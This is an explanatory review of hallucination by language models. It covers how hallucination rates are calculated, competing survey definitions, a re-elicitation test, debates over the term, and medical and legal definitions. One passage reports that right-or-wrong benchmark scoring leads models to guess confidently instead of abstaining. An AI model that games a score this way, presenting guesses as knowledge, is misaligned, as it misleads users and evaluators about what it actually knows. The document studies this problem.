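# Hallucination by language models in medicine, law and factual question answering: definitions, measured rates and invented sources

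## What hallucination is and how a hallucination rate is calculated

In artificial intelligence, a hallucination is text from a language model that is false or unsupported but reads as if it were true. A language model (often LLM, for large language model) is the kind of program behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. It may give the wrong dose when answering a medical question, reverse the ruling when describing a court case, or cite an article that does not exist. Older models often produced obvious nonsense. Alansari and Luqman (2025) point out in *Large Language Models Hallucination* that the fluency of modern models makes their errors harder to spot.

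Published hallucination rates range from about 1% to over 80%. Some of that spread reflects real differences between models and tasks, but much of it comes from how studies calculate the rate. Brunello (2026) notes in *Hallucinations in Large Language Models* that the field still lacks a quantitative definition, so each study must decide what to count and what to divide by.

### How a model produces text

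A language model works with tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given the text so far, it computes a probability for every token that could come next. The software picks one, usually a likely one, adds it to the text and repeats the computation on the longer text. The probability of a whole passage is the product of these steps:

p(w₁ w₂ … wₙ) = p(w₁) × p(w₂ | w₁) × … × p(wₙ | w₁ … wₙ₋₁)

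Each factor is the probability of one token given all the tokens before it. The formula has no term for whether the passage is true. An early mistake can also lead to more mistakes, because the probabilities of later tokens depend on it. Brunello lists this effect as "snowballing".

In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked the model DeepSeek-V3 three times for Adam Tauman Kalai's birthday, telling it to answer only if it knew. It answered 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, all of which were wrong, because Kalai's birthday is in the autumn.

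Hallucination comes partly from pretraining, the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict the next token in a large body of text. Spelling and grammar follow patterns, so a model that has processed enough text rarely gets them wrong, but birthdays follow no pattern it could learn. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025), a web article for general readers, compares this to labelling photographs of pets. An algorithm can learn to label them "cat" or "dog", but no algorithm can learn to label them with the animal's birthday. A language model learns how birthdays appear in sentences, so it can produce a well-formed date even when it has not learned the correct one.

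*Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026), the *Nature* version of an earlier paper, proves that pretraining leads to errors even when the training text contains none. For arbitrary facts such as birthdays, the error rate after pretraining is at least roughly the share of those facts that appear exactly once in the training text. If 20% of birthdays appear only once, the model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. The argument builds on Alan Turing's method of estimating how much a sample has missed from the share of items that appear in it exactly once.

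The proof covers a simplified setting and a model that has only been pretrained, and its predictions hold better for some kinds of fact than for others. Models rarely get the capital of a country wrong, since capitals appear often in the training text. Most published works also appear many times, on authors' web pages and in other papers' bibliographies, so the bound predicts few errors in references, yet models have often invented them. Kalai and colleagues suggest that a neural network may be worse than a database at storing titles.

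Developers then train the model further, which reduces false answers but does not eliminate them. Kalai and colleagues partly blame the tests that developers use to compare models. Most of these tests give one point for a right answer and none for a wrong answer or an abstention, in which the model declines to answer or says it does not know. A random guess at a birthday has a 1 in 365 chance of earning the point, while an abstention has none, so a model tuned to score well on such tests learns to guess.

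All of this concerns closed-book questions, which a model must answer from its training alone. Many products instead use retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), in which the system searches a collection of documents for relevant passages and gives them to the model with the question. The model then writes its answer from those passages, still one token at a time. Retrieval can supply facts that the training text lacked, and several studies have found that it reduces hallucination, but it does not eliminate it. Kalai and colleagues (2025) observe that right-or-wrong scoring still rewards a guess when the search finds nothing useful. The model can also misstate what an accurate passage says. In Brunello's example, the retrieved text gives the height of the Eiffel Tower as 330 metres (1,083 feet), and the model answers that it is 1,083 metres tall. A checker can compare a RAG answer with the facts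 or with the retrieved text, and the results can differ if the text is wrong or out of date.

### What counts as an error

Many tests of short factual questions grade each response as one of three things: correct, incorrect or not attempted. Wei, Nguyen and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring short-form factuality in large language models*, used these grades for SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 questions with one short answer each. One question is which Dutch player scored in open play against Argentina at the 2022 men's World Cup, and the answer is Wout Weghorst. A response that names Weghorst but adds, with some doubt, that Virgil van Dijk also scored is graded incorrect, because under the SimpleQA rules a response that contradicts the correct answer is incorrect even if the contradiction is hedged.

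Other researchers would count hallucinations differently. Kim, Gal and colleagues (2026) argue in *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?* that hedged errors should not count as hallucinations, because the hedge warns the reader. Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025) added a fourth grade in *AA-Omniscience*, partly correct, for answers that are accurate but not precise enough, such as "25" where the key has "24.8".

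The wording of a question also affects the measured rate. *PhantomBench* (2026) tests models on concepts that do not exist and counts any failure to abstain as a hallucination. The rate was 33.4% when the question asked what a concept meant, but 16.2% when it asked whether the concept existed.

A hallucination rate is harder to define for long answers, because a single answer may contain dozens of claims. *How Much Do Legal RAG Systems Still Hallucinate?* (2026) uses two measures. The claim-level rate is the share of all claims that are hallucinated, and the answer-level rate is the share of answers with at least one hallucinated claim. If a system writes ten answers of ten claims each, and five of the answers contain one false claim, the claim-level rate is 5% and the answer-level rate is 50%. The paper also gives a strict version of each measure, which counts a claim as hallucinated only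 if the evidence contradicts it. The ordinary versions also count claims that lack support, some of which may be true.

### What the errors are divided by

Suppose a model is asked 100 questions. It gets 60 right and 25 wrong, and it declines to answer 15. Its hallucination rate is 25% of all questions, 29% of the 85 it attempted, or 62.5% of the 40 it did not get right. A second model also gets 60 right, but it gets only 5 wrong and declines 35.

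| | First model | Second model |
|---|---|---|
| Right | 60 | 60 |
| Wrong | 25 | 5 |
| Declined | 15 | 35 |
| Accuracy (right ÷ all questions) | 60% | 60% |
| Wrong ÷ all questions | 25% | 5% |
| Wrong ÷ questions attempted | 29% | 8% |
| Wrong ÷ questions not answered correctly | 62.5% | 12.5% |

The two models have the same accuracy, although the first gives five times as many false answers.

Researchers use all three denominators. *When Should LLMs Abstain?* (2026) reports wrong answers as a share of all questions and, separately, of attempted ones. Jackson and colleagues divide by all responses that were not fully right, including partly correct answers and abstentions, and *MedMemoryBench* (2026), a medical test, uses a similar formula. The rate over all questions estimates how often a user will get a false answer to questions like these. The rate over attempted questions estimates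 how likely an answer is to be wrong once the model has given one. The third rate measures how often the model gives a wrong answer when it does not have the right one, so it can be high even for a very accurate model. A model that gets 95 questions right, gets 5 wrong and never abstains has a rate of 5% by either of the first two methods and 100% by the third.

Readers can often convert a hallucination rate from one denominator to another. Jackson and colleagues found that GPT-5, at its high reasoning setting, had an accuracy of 39% and a hallucination rate of 81%. The 81% applies to the 61% of questions that the model did not get right, so it gave a wrong answer to about 49% of all questions.

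Pairs like the one in the table occur in practice. In *KGHaluBench* (2026), two small models, Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-9B, each gave an acceptable answer 38.80% of the time, but Llama hallucinated on 30.00% of the questions and Gemma on 58.67%, because Llama abstained far more often. The more accurate model can even give more false answers. On SimpleQA, Kalai and colleagues (2026) found that OpenAI's o4-mini got 20.6% right and 76.8% wrong, while GPT-5-mini got 16.0% right and 20.8% wrong.

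A model can also get a low hallucination rate by declining to answer, since one that declines every question never hallucinates. For this reason, *When Should LLMs Abstain?* pairs accuracy on attempted questions with coverage, the share of questions attempted, which is 85% for the first model in the example and 65% for the second. Jackson and colleagues use an index that subtracts the number of wrong answers from the number of right ones and expresses the result as a percentage of all questions, which gives the two example models 35 and 55. This does not fully solve the problem, because a model that always abstained would score 0, which would have placed it fourth among the 36 models they tested.

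An experiment may divide the number of fabricated references by all the references a model supplied. An audit of published work may divide the number of papers containing a fabricated reference by the number of papers checked. If 1,000 papers have 40 references each, and ten of the papers each contain one fabricated reference, the rate is 1% of papers but 0.025% of references.

### Who judges the answers

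A person or program has to decide which answers are wrong. On tests with an answer key, another language model usually compares each response with the key. Wei and colleagues read 300 of their automatic grader's decisions and disagreed with two. Short answers suit this method, though *SimpleQA Verified* (2025) documents cases in which automatic graders disagreed about whether an answer was correct or whether the model had attempted one. The key can also contain errors. Wei and colleagues had another person answer 1,000 of their questions, examined the mismatches and estimated that about 3% of the benchmark was faulty, so a flawless model could lose around three percentage points.

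The choice of judge matters more when answers are long or technical. In *Mitigating Hallucinations in Medical Question Answering on ESC Cardiology Guidelines* (2026), a verifier flagged 606 possible hallucinations in answers about European heart guidelines. An expert audit confirmed 284 of them, so reporting the raw flags would have more than doubled the count. Of the rest, 235 were the verifier's mistakes and 87 came from differences between sources or versions.

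Studies with two or more judges usually report how well the judges agreed. The plain figure is the percentage of items to which they gave the same label. Cohen's kappa corrects that figure for the agreement that two judges would reach by chance, and *SWE-MISBEHAVIOR* (2026), a benchmark for software agents, gives the standard formula:

κ = (Pₒ − Pₑ) / (1 − Pₑ)

Here Pₒ is the observed agreement and Pₑ is the agreement expected by chance, given how often each judge uses each label. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no better than chance. The correction has a large effect when hallucinations are rare. Suppose two doctors read 100 answers and each marks five as hallucinated, but they have only one marked answer in common. They agree on 92 answers, but they would be expected to agree on 90.5 by chance alone, so kappa is about 0.16. Two judges can therefore have a high percentage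 of agreement overall and still disagree about nearly all the answers that either of them marked as hallucinated.

Kappas of 0.60 or 0.80 are common thresholds for strong agreement. *Judge's Verdict* (2025) reports a kappa of 0.80 between people grading answers. *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* (2026) found kappas of 0.59 to 0.88 between AI judges and human raters across ten studies. Agreement was much lower in *HALLMARK* (2026), where three AI models judged whether 132 citations were real. The kappa among the three models, using a version of the statistic for more than two raters, was 0.24. By majority vote they caught nearly all of the 80 fabricated citations, but they also rejected about two thirds of the 52 real ones. The real papers were hard cases that earlier labelling had wrongly marked as fabricated. Even so, a database search is a safer way to check whether a paper exists.

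### The kinds of evidence

Studies make these choices differently, so an average of their rates would not mean much. The scoping review *Artificial intelligence hallucinations in large language models for medical education and healthcare* did not pool the numbers from its 21 sources, partly because the sources defined hallucination in different ways. It makes more sense to look at each kind of evidence separately and consider which questions it can help answer.

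Tests with answer keys use the same questions for every model, so they can show which models err more often on those questions and whether newer ones do better. Some medical tests deliberately include a false detail in the question to measure how often a model accepts it. Expert grading suits longer and more realistic answers. A doctor can judge whether an error might harm a patient, and a lawyer can check whether a cited case supports the point it is cited for.

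Experiments that ask models for references measure how often a model invents a source. Audits of published papers count the fabricated references that authors, reviewers and editors failed to catch. These audits cannot give a model's error rate, because nobody knows how many references came from a model or how many false ones the authors removed before publication. Court records show what happens when invented authorities reach a judge, but they cover only the cases in which somebody noticed.

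## How general surveys of the literature define hallucination

Computer scientists first used the word "hallucination" for something useful. *Confidently Nonsensical?* (Narayanan Venkit, Chakravorti and colleagues, 2024) traces it to a paper from 2000 on sharpening low-resolution images, where it meant generating new pixels. In 2015 the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy used it in a blog post about a language model that invented web addresses. The word became common after OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, and by then it usually meant a fault.

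Across four surveys, the first from 2022, the definition of hallucination has widened from text that departs from a source document to any false or unsupported text.

### From unfaithful text to false text

Ji, Lee and colleagues (2022), in *Survey of Hallucination in Natural Language Generation*, reviewed research on programs that summarise, translate, hold conversations or turn tables into prose. Such programs usually work from a source, so the survey defines hallucination as output that is nonsensical or unfaithful to that source. It uses two categories from earlier research:

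- An intrinsic hallucination contradicts the source.
- An extrinsic hallucination adds something that the source neither supports nor contradicts.

In the survey's example, an article reports that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approved the first Ebola vaccine in 2019. A summary that gives the year as 2021 contains an intrinsic hallucination. A summary that says China has started trials of a COVID-19 vaccine, which the article does not mention, contains an extrinsic hallucination. The addition may be true, and Ji and colleagues note that true additions can make a text more informative. If a model produces a real email address memorised from its training text, they count that as a hallucination too, because the address does not appear in the source.

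This definition is hard to apply when a user asks a question without supplying a document. Ji and colleagues found no standard definition of hallucination for question answering, where researchers mostly treated world knowledge as the source. They also recommended using "faithfulness" for agreement with the text the model was given and "factuality" for agreement with the world. Some earlier researchers had used "factuality" for both.

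The use of the word "hallucination" changed as chatbots made it common to ask a model questions without giving it a source document. *A New Benchmark and Reverse Validation Method for Passage-level Hallucination Detection* (2023) notes that recent work on large language models used the word only for false statements and unverifiable inventions. Under this usage, a true statement that a summary added to its source no longer counted as a hallucination.

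*Siren's Song in the AI Ocean* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2025), a survey that first appeared in 2023, classifies hallucinations by what the output conflicts with. An input-conflicting hallucination departs from the user's instructions or text. In the survey's example, a model summarizing a passage about a friend named Hill changes the name to Lucas. A context-conflicting hallucination contradicts something the model wrote earlier, as when an answer about the head of the NBA first refers to Adam Silver and later to his predecessor, Stern. A fact-conflicting hallucination contradicts established knowledge, as when a model names the wrong mother for King Afonso II of Portugal.

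Zhang and colleagues also class all unverifiable content as fact-conflicting. They concede that this is debatable, since nobody can verify an idea for a research paper either, but they wanted a rule that was clear and easy to apply. Their definition excludes under-informative answers, such as "Sorry, I don't know" from a model that should be able to help, and ambiguous ones, such as describing Paris only as the capital of a European country.

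Huang, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *A Survey on Hallucination in Large Language Models*, divide hallucination into two main types, factuality and faithfulness hallucination. According to *Factuality of Large Language Models* (2024), faithfulness hallucination combines the input-conflicting and context-conflicting types from *Siren's Song* and adds errors of logic. The examples below come from Alansari and Luqman, who restate the subtypes.

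| Type | Subtype | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Factuality | Contradiction | The model names Jeddah as the capital of Saudi Arabia, which is Riyadh. |
| Factuality | Fabrication | The model says that Sarah Collins travelled to Mars in 2022. |
| Faithfulness | Instruction | The user asks for a translation into Arabic, and the model writes a new sentence in English. |
| Faithfulness | Context | The user supplies a sentence about plastic harming marine life, and the model says that it disrupts recycling in cities. |
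| Faithfulness | Logic | The model works out 5 + 5 × 5 as 50. |

The types overlap, since the answer to the sum is also factually wrong. But *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026) still uses the division.

Alansari and Luqman define hallucination as fluent, grammatical text that is factually inaccurate or unsupported by external evidence. The definition covers answers with or without a source document. They distinguish hallucination from creativity, which they describe as deliberate. They accept a grey area, however, because invented material can be welcome in creative writing.

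Surveys have also given older terms new meanings. Alansari and Luqman classify naming Charles Dickens as the author of *Pride and Prejudice* as an intrinsic hallucination, although the user supplied no document for the model to contradict. *A comprehensive taxonomy of hallucinations in Large Language Models* (2025) describes extrinsic hallucinations as inconsistent with the training data. *Loki's Dance of Illusions* (2025) counts even a correct statement as a hallucination if nothing in the training data supports it. Outsiders can rarely apply that rule, because most developers do not publish their training data.

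### One false sentence under four definitions

A model that writes "The FDA approved the first Ebola vaccine in 2021" is wrong, because the approval came in 2019. How to classify the error depends on the survey and on what the user gave the model.

| What the user supplied | Ji and colleagues | Zhang and colleagues | Huang and colleagues | Alansari and Luqman |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| An article that gives 2019 | Intrinsic | Input-conflicting and fact-conflicting | Faithfulness and factuality | Inaccurate; intrinsic |
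| An article that gives no date | Extrinsic | Input-conflicting and fact-conflicting | Factuality, arguably also faithfulness | Inaccurate; extrinsic |
| An article that wrongly gives 2021 | Not a hallucination | Fact-conflicting | Factuality | Inaccurate |
| No article | No settled label | Fact-conflicting | Factuality | Inaccurate; intrinsic |

The definitions disagree most when the article itself is wrong. If a model copies a wrong date from the article, its sentence is faithful to the source, so Ji and colleagues' definition does not count it as a hallucination, while the other three do. A developer testing a summarising tool might accept the copied error, but it would be unacceptable to a reader who wants to know when the vaccine was approved.

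When there is no source article, surveys that use the same pair of terms can classify the same error differently. Alansari and Luqman's treatment of the Dickens error implies that the wrong date is intrinsic. *A comprehensive taxonomy of hallucinations in Large Language Models* uses "intrinsic" only for text that contradicts the user's input, and in the Dickens example there is no input to contradict.

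Another of Zhang and colleagues' examples shows how they would label the case where the article gives no date. They gave the model Llama 3.1 70B several paragraphs about Steve Jobs and asked which temple in Japan his mentor had returned to. The model named a temple that the paragraphs did not mention, and Zhang and colleagues called the answer input-conflicting. Their category therefore includes answers that add to the input as well as answers that contradict it.

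The two surveys can also classify a true sentence differently. If the article gives no date and the model correctly supplies 2019, Ji and colleagues count the sentence as an extrinsic hallucination, but Huang and colleagues do not count it as a factuality hallucination.

*A Unified Definition of Hallucination* (2025) proposes that researchers specify three things before they call anything a hallucination: the reference world, meaning the facts or documents that count as true; the inputs that the model could see; and a conflict policy, meaning a rule for which source to believe when sources disagree. In the Ebola example, the copied date is acceptable if the policy gives priority to the article, but a hallucination if it gives priority to the outside world. Researchers could still choose different reference worlds, but readers would know which one they had used.

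*SemEval-2024 Shared Task 6* (2024), a competition to detect hallucinations automatically, found that people disagreed about whether individual cases counted as hallucination, and that hallucination was a matter of degree. The best systems misclassified one item in six, and results on the more ambiguous items were no better than random guessing.

### How researchers use the word

Many papers do not follow any of the surveys' definitions. *AI Hallucinations* (Maleki, Padmanabhan and Dutta, 2024) reports a search of 14 databases for work published from January 2013 to the start of October 2023. Of the 3,753 records found, 333 defined the term for language models, either directly or through a paper they cited. Researchers in machine translation alone had described hallucinated text as "fluent but irrelevant", "fluent but inadequate" and "abnormal and unrelated". The search found hardly any definitions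 from outside computer science that predated ChatGPT. The final collection included 82 from health and 16 from law and ethics, fields that have since developed their own definitions.

Narayanan Venkit and colleagues audited 103 papers on hallucination, dated up to March 2024, from the ACL Anthology, an archive of research on language processing. Only 44 of the papers defined the term, while 87 tried to measure it, so at least 43 tried to measure hallucination without defining it. The audit found 31 different ways of conceiving of hallucination, built from features such as confidence, contradiction of the source and conflict with facts. About 35% of the papers that measured hallucination relied on statistical comparisons between texts, using 25 different metrics, and about 10% relied on human judges alone.

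In a more recent audit, Kim and colleagues sorted 91 papers by how they defined hallucination. These were all the text-based papers with "hallucination" in the title from five major conferences on machine learning and language processing between 2021 and 2025.

| Definition of hallucination | Papers | Share |
|---|---|---|
| A confident or plausible error | 32 | 35% |
| Any factual error, however confident | 36 | 40% |
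| Output unfaithful to a supplied text | 19 | 21% |
| Output that is logically inconsistent with itself | 4 | 4% |

Kim and colleagues assigned a definition to every paper, whereas Narayanan Venkit and colleagues separately counted the papers that gave no definition. Comparing the two audits therefore cannot show whether researchers have become better at defining their terms.

Kim and colleagues also surveyed a small sample of 24 researchers who had been first author on hallucination papers, before showing them the team's own proposals. Of these, 23 said that researchers should distinguish hallucination from uncertainty, but only four said that their own work did so. Because "uncertainty" here covered both a model's admissions of doubt and researchers' methods for estimating how unsure a model is, the result does not show that the 23 would leave hedged errors out of a hallucination rate.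 When asked which distinctions mattered for classifying hallucinations, 19 chose the one between a model lacking a piece of knowledge and having it but misapplying it.

### Asking the question again

Kim and colleagues propose a test for that last distinction. They count only confident errors as hallucinations, and they treat a response as confident unless it openly expresses doubt. They do not use fluency as the criterion, as Alansari and Luqman do, because nearly everything that current models write is fluent. Their "re-elicitation test" then checks whether the model can give the right answer when someone asks in another way:

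1. Ask the model a question with a known answer. If the response is correct, there is nothing to classify.
2. If it is not correct, ask again with paraphrases, different instructions and different settings for how the software picks each token. None of these changes may add a hint.
3. If any response is correct, label the question a semantic illusion.
4. If no response is correct but at least one expresses doubt or declines to answer, label the question expressed uncertainty.
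5. If every response is wrong and none expresses doubt, label the question a confabulation.

The term "semantic illusion" comes from psychology. People who are asked how many animals of each kind Moses took on the ark often answer "two", although they know that the ark was Noah's. "Confabulation" is a clinical term for the false accounts that some patients, including people with brain damage, give to fill gaps in their memory. By analogy, calling a model's error a semantic illusion suggests that the model has the fact but has misapplied it, while calling it a confabulation suggests that the model lacks the fact or cannot retrieve it.

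Kim and colleagues tried the test on two fairly small open models, Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 3 12B, using closed-book questions from SimpleQA and TriviaQA. They wrote three instructions that asked only for an answer. In a second version, they added a fourth that told the model to say "I don't know" if it was uncertain. With ten paraphrases per question, the questions that the models did not answer correctly at first received these labels:

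| Label | Answer-only instructions | With "I don't know" instruction added |
|---|---|---|
| Confabulation | 0.36 | 0.04 |
| Semantic illusion | 0.62 | 0.64 |
| Expressed uncertainty | 0.02 | 0.32 |

Most of the confabulations became expressed uncertainty, which suggests that the models could often signal doubt about these questions when an instruction invited it. They may still have given as many false answers to the original questions, because the test labels each question by all the responses to it. A single "I don't know" removes a question from the confabulation group even if the model never answers it correctly, so someone who asked only the original question could still have received a confident false answer.

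Under the formal definition, a question also counts as a semantic illusion if a model first says "I don't know" and then answers a paraphrase of it correctly. Kim and colleagues count semantic illusions as hallucinations so, oddly, a model can hallucinate by this definition without ever making a confident error.

Rephrasing usually failed even for questions labelled semantic illusions. For the typical question of this kind, Gemma answered about 17% of the paraphrases correctly and Llama about 13%. Some of those correct answers may have been lucky guesses, since one success among many attempts is enough for the label.

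The labels helped predict which errors researchers could fix. Kim and colleagues tested 14 published methods for detecting or correcting hallucinations. Under the answer-only instructions, methods based on estimates of uncertainty corrected about 30% of the semantic illusions they flagged, but only about 4% of the confabulations. Methods that supplied outside knowledge corrected about 20% of confabulations. Kim and colleagues recommend rephrasing a question before adding a retrieval system, because rephrasing takes little effort. Most of the papers in their audit that concluded a model needed outside knowledge had not tried rephrasing.

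Seven detectors based on uncertainty gave their highest average hallucination score, 0.61, to questions with the expressed uncertainty label, compared with 0.54 for confabulations and 0.43 for semantic illusions. This raises a problem for earlier research, because a detector can look effective partly by flagging cases in which the model expresses doubt.

One objection is that the correction results are circular, because a confabulation is by definition an error that persists through many attempts to get a better answer. Kim and colleagues reply that the 14 methods were given only the original question, and that the gap also appeared in methods that do not use paraphrases. That answers part of the objection, but questions that a model gets wrong on every attempt are still likely to be harder than questions it sometimes gets right, whatever the correction method.

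The labels also depend on which paraphrases the researchers try. An extra paraphrase can turn a confabulation into a semantic illusion, but not the reverse, so the share of confabulations is an upper limit on how often the knowledge is inaccessible. The labels settled fairly quickly, with those based on ten paraphrases agreeing with those based on 30 at a kappa of about 0.8. Kim and colleagues checked this stability on a few other models, but they compared the 14 methods only on Llama and Gemma, so the gaps could differ in size for larger models or long answers.

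### Whether "hallucination" is the right word

Ji and colleagues defend the term by analogy with psychology, where a hallucination is a perception that feels real but has no appropriate outside stimulus. Hallucinated text likewise seems to be based on real information, and readers find it hard to distinguish from text that is.

According to Maleki and colleagues, Østergaard and colleagues objected to the term "hallucination" in the journal *Schizophrenia Bulletin*. They said it is a misnomer, because AI systems have no senses and their errors come from data and prompts. They also said it stigmatises people with mental illness, particularly schizophrenia, by naming a machine's faults after one of their symptoms. In Northeastern University's *What are AI chatbots actually doing when they ‘hallucinate’?*, the AI researcher Usama Fayyad also objects that the word attributes intent to a model.

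The MIT Press Reader's *“Hallucinating” AIs Sound Creative, but Let’s Not Celebrate Being Wrong* objects that the word implies a model checks its statements against reality when it is not hallucinating, whereas it produces true and false sentences in the same way. The article suggests it might be better to call all of the output hallucination. Scientific American's *AI's Bullshitting Obscures Who's to Blame for Its Mistakes* prefers "bullshit", which the philosopher Harry Frankfurt used for speech by people who do not care whether what they say is true. Both terms describe how models produce all text, so researchers can't use either to count false statements.

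"Confabulation" has support among doctors. AuntMinnie's *Does ChatGPT really hallucinate?* reports on a letter in *JAMA Internal Medicine* in which the psychiatrist Joseph Thornton called the term more appropriate than "hallucination" and closer to clinical usage. People who confabulate produce false memories without meaning to deceive, and the term does not imply a false perception. However, Maleki and colleagues point out that it is also linked to mental health conditions, so the concern about stigma remains. In *Just noise in the neurons*, von Csefalvay calls it "just as bad". Kim and colleagues consider it too narrow as a general term because in medicine it refers to errors caused by missing or inaccessible memories.

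Maleki and colleagues prefer "fabrication", which they think covers many of the same cases without the negative associations. They also suggest "stochastic parroting" to describe the cause, and "hasty generalization" for claims that go beyond the data. "Fabrication" fits an invented journal article well but is less natural for a summary that gets a date wrong. It can also suggest a deliberate lie, an objection one researcher raised in a survey by Narayanan Venkit and colleagues.

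That survey collected 171 usable responses, mostly from academics. About 54% of respondents either preferred "hallucination" or had no other term to suggest. The paper also reports that 40.46% favoured "fabrication", but it does not make clear whether this is a share of all respondents or only of those who suggested another word. If it is the latter, about 18% of all respondents favoured "fabrication". The team recruited participants from US universities and through its own social networks, so the results may not represent the whole field.

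The case for keeping "hallucination" is largely practical, since it is already the common term and covers both invented facts and misreadings of a supplied text. Kim and colleagues keep it as the general term for this reason and use "confabulation" for one type of error within it. A new name would also not settle which errors to count. Maleki and colleagues found that researchers who used "confabulation" or "fabrication" instead also defined those words in different ways or not at all.

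## How medical and legal studies define hallucination

General surveys define hallucination by comparing a model's text with a source document or with the facts. Many medical researchers also count advice that could harm a patient as hallucination, even if every statement in it is true. Legal researchers also consider the legal authority for an answer, because lawyers have to support their statements of law with cases, statutes or rules.

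### Medical definitions

Some medical papers use a definition close to the general one. *Mitigating hallucinations in healthcare AI* (2026), a systematic review, describes hallucination as content that seems plausible and authoritative but is incorrect or entirely fabricated.

Kim, Jeong and colleagues (2025), in *Medical Hallucination in Foundation Models and Their Impact on Healthcare*, define hallucination much more broadly, as any instance in which a model generates misleading medical content. (They are a different team from the Kim and colleagues who devised the re-elicitation test.) They sort hallucinations into twelve types in five groups.

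| Group | Types | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Factual errors | Non-factual, factual, input-conflicting | The model recommends "Penmerol", a drug that does not exist. |
| Outdated references | Memory-based | The model bases advice about blood pressure on an obsolete or non-existent guideline. |
| Spurious correlations | Bias-induced, amalgamated, multimodal integration | The model tells a diabetic patient with a skin infection to put insulin on the skin. |
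| Fabricated sources or guidelines | Procedural, research | The model reports the results of a drug trial that never took place. |
| Incomplete chains of reasoning | Reasoning, decision-making, diagnostic | The model diagnoses pneumonia although the laboratory results do not fit it. |

The groups overlap. One example of incomplete reasoning, the claim that lung infections are the main cause of congestive heart failure, is also a factual error. The names can also be confusing, since both "factual" and "non-factual" hallucinations are false statements.

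The reasoning group includes mistakes that doctors also make, such as premature closure, the bias of settling on a plausible diagnosis without properly considering the alternatives. Kim, Jeong and colleagues describe a similar tendency in language models, but attribute it to statistical patterns in the training data, not to human psychology.

The paper also applies the definition strictly. In one example, a patient's notes record that she denied having oedema, a swelling caused by trapped fluid, but a model's summary said she denied leg swelling. The paper lists this as a hallucination because oedema can affect any part of the body.

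Elsewhere the same paper describes medical hallucinations as incorrect or misleading information that "could adversely affect clinical decision making and patient outcomes". *Magnitude and Impact of Hallucinations in Tabular Synthetic Health Data* (2025) quotes this definition and notes that it covers biased conclusions, reasoning errors and potential harm as well as false facts. The two definitions can classify the same error differently. For example, the wrong year for the discovery of penicillin is arguably misleading medical content, but it is unlikely to affect anyone's treatment.

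Pan, Jian and colleagues (2026), in *Addressing benchmarking gaps in large language models for health and medicine*, report a red-teaming study, in which researchers deliberately try to make a system fail. They divide medical hallucination into seven categories:

1. False or outdated medical facts.
2. Incorrect, misrepresented or fabricated citations.
3. Faulty medical reasoning.
4. Neglect, distortion or fabrication of details from the user's prompt.
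5. Harmful or unsafe recommendations.
6. Failure to follow explicit or implicit instructions.
7. Other inaccuracies, such as confusing gender with biological sex.

Each category has its own AI checker. A coordinating model sends every answer to the fact and safety checkers, and to the others when they seem relevant. The system correctly classified 81.9% of 260 examples that experts had already reviewed. Agreement with doctors' judgements depended heavily on the underlying model, with a kappa of 0.64 for a detector built on GPT models and 0.37 for one built on Claude.

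Pan and colleagues used the detector on answers from 15 models to 131 prompts. All of the prompts had previously caused GPT-3.5 or GPT-4 to hallucinate, so the results do not show how often models hallucinate on ordinary medical questions. They do show how much the definition matters. The paper's averages for different groups of models imply that the detector flagged about 67% of all answers, but found false or outdated facts in only about 37%. (The paper's headline rate is 74%, apparently because it adjusts for the detector's own mistakes.)

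Other definitions cover faults of style, which can occur without any false statement. In *Can large language models serve as consultants for forensic cause of death analysis?*, Fu, Qin and colleagues (2026) had models analyse 118 real deaths and asked two forensic experts to look for six types of hallucination. One type is an unsuitable tone, such as casual or emotional language in an autopsy report. Another is pointless repetition, as when a model keeps repeating a phrase.

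### Arguments for and against a broad medical definition

The main argument for a broad definition is that advice based on true statements can still be dangerous. In one example from Kim, Jeong and colleagues, a model recommends tetracycline to a pregnant woman with suspected Lyme disease. Tetracyclines can treat Lyme disease, but amoxicillin is the safe choice in pregnancy. A checker that looked only for false statements about the disease and its treatments might accept the answer.

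Kim, Jeong and colleagues also argue that medicine needs its own definition because models make these errors in tasks such as diagnosis and treatment planning, where a mistake can quickly affect a patient. The errors often contain correct terminology and seem logical, so a reader without medical training may not notice them. In *Artificial intelligence hallucinations in large language models for medical education and healthcare*, the team attributed more than 64% of hallucinations to poor reasoning rather than gaps in knowledge, so a definition that left out reasoning could miss a large share of them.

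However, a single broad rate combines problems that need different solutions. Giving a model access to current guidelines may correct an outdated fact, but it will not necessarily make the model follow instructions or use a suitable tone. A broad definition also makes it hard to distinguish hallucination from other errors. *On Hallucinations in Artificial Intelligence–Generated Content for Nuclear Medicine Imaging* (2026) notes that earlier studies did not separate the two.

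Broad definitions also require more judgement. A database can show whether a drug exists, but someone has to decide whether advice is misleading, and the answer may depend on the patient and the reader. The doctors who assessed answers for Kim, Jeong and colleagues reached only moderate agreement on the type of hallucination and the level of risk. According to the scoping review, this suggests that wrong, incomplete, unsuitable and unsafe answers can be hard to tell apart.

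Researchers can avoid some of these problems by reporting each kind of fault separately, as Pan and colleagues do. The doctors working with Kim, Jeong and colleagues recorded the type of each hallucination and separately rated its risk from 0 (no risk) to 5 (catastrophic). Readers can then set aside harmless errors, or look only at invented facts, without accepting the whole definition.

The scoping review did not pool the numbers from its 21 sources, partly because they defined hallucination differently. It selected these sources from 2,051 records published up to July 2026, and only five were empirical studies. The sources also differed in design, model, healthcare setting and outcome measure. For example, a study of clinical pharmacy found that 75% of the AI systems it tested overlooked contraindications, which are reasons not to give a patient a drug. A study of urology instead compared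 a retrieval system with a baseline model and found that the retrieval system gave better responses in 88.5% of comparisons.

### Legal definitions

Dahl, Magesh and colleagues (2024), in *Large Legal Fictions*, define legal hallucinations as text that is not consistent with legal facts. Their typology has three parts, based on what the text conflicts with:

- **The prompt.** A user supplies a judge's opinion, and the model misdescribes it.
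- **The training text.** The model produces something that contradicts its training text or does not follow from it, such as a new legal argument.
- **The facts of the world.** The model misstates the law.

As in *Loki's Dance of Illusions*, the second kind can include correct statements. Dahl and colleagues give the example of a model trained only on *Pride and Prejudice* that correctly gives Voldemort's real name as Tom Marvolo Riddle. They add that lawyers may welcome some departures from the training text, such as an original analogy.

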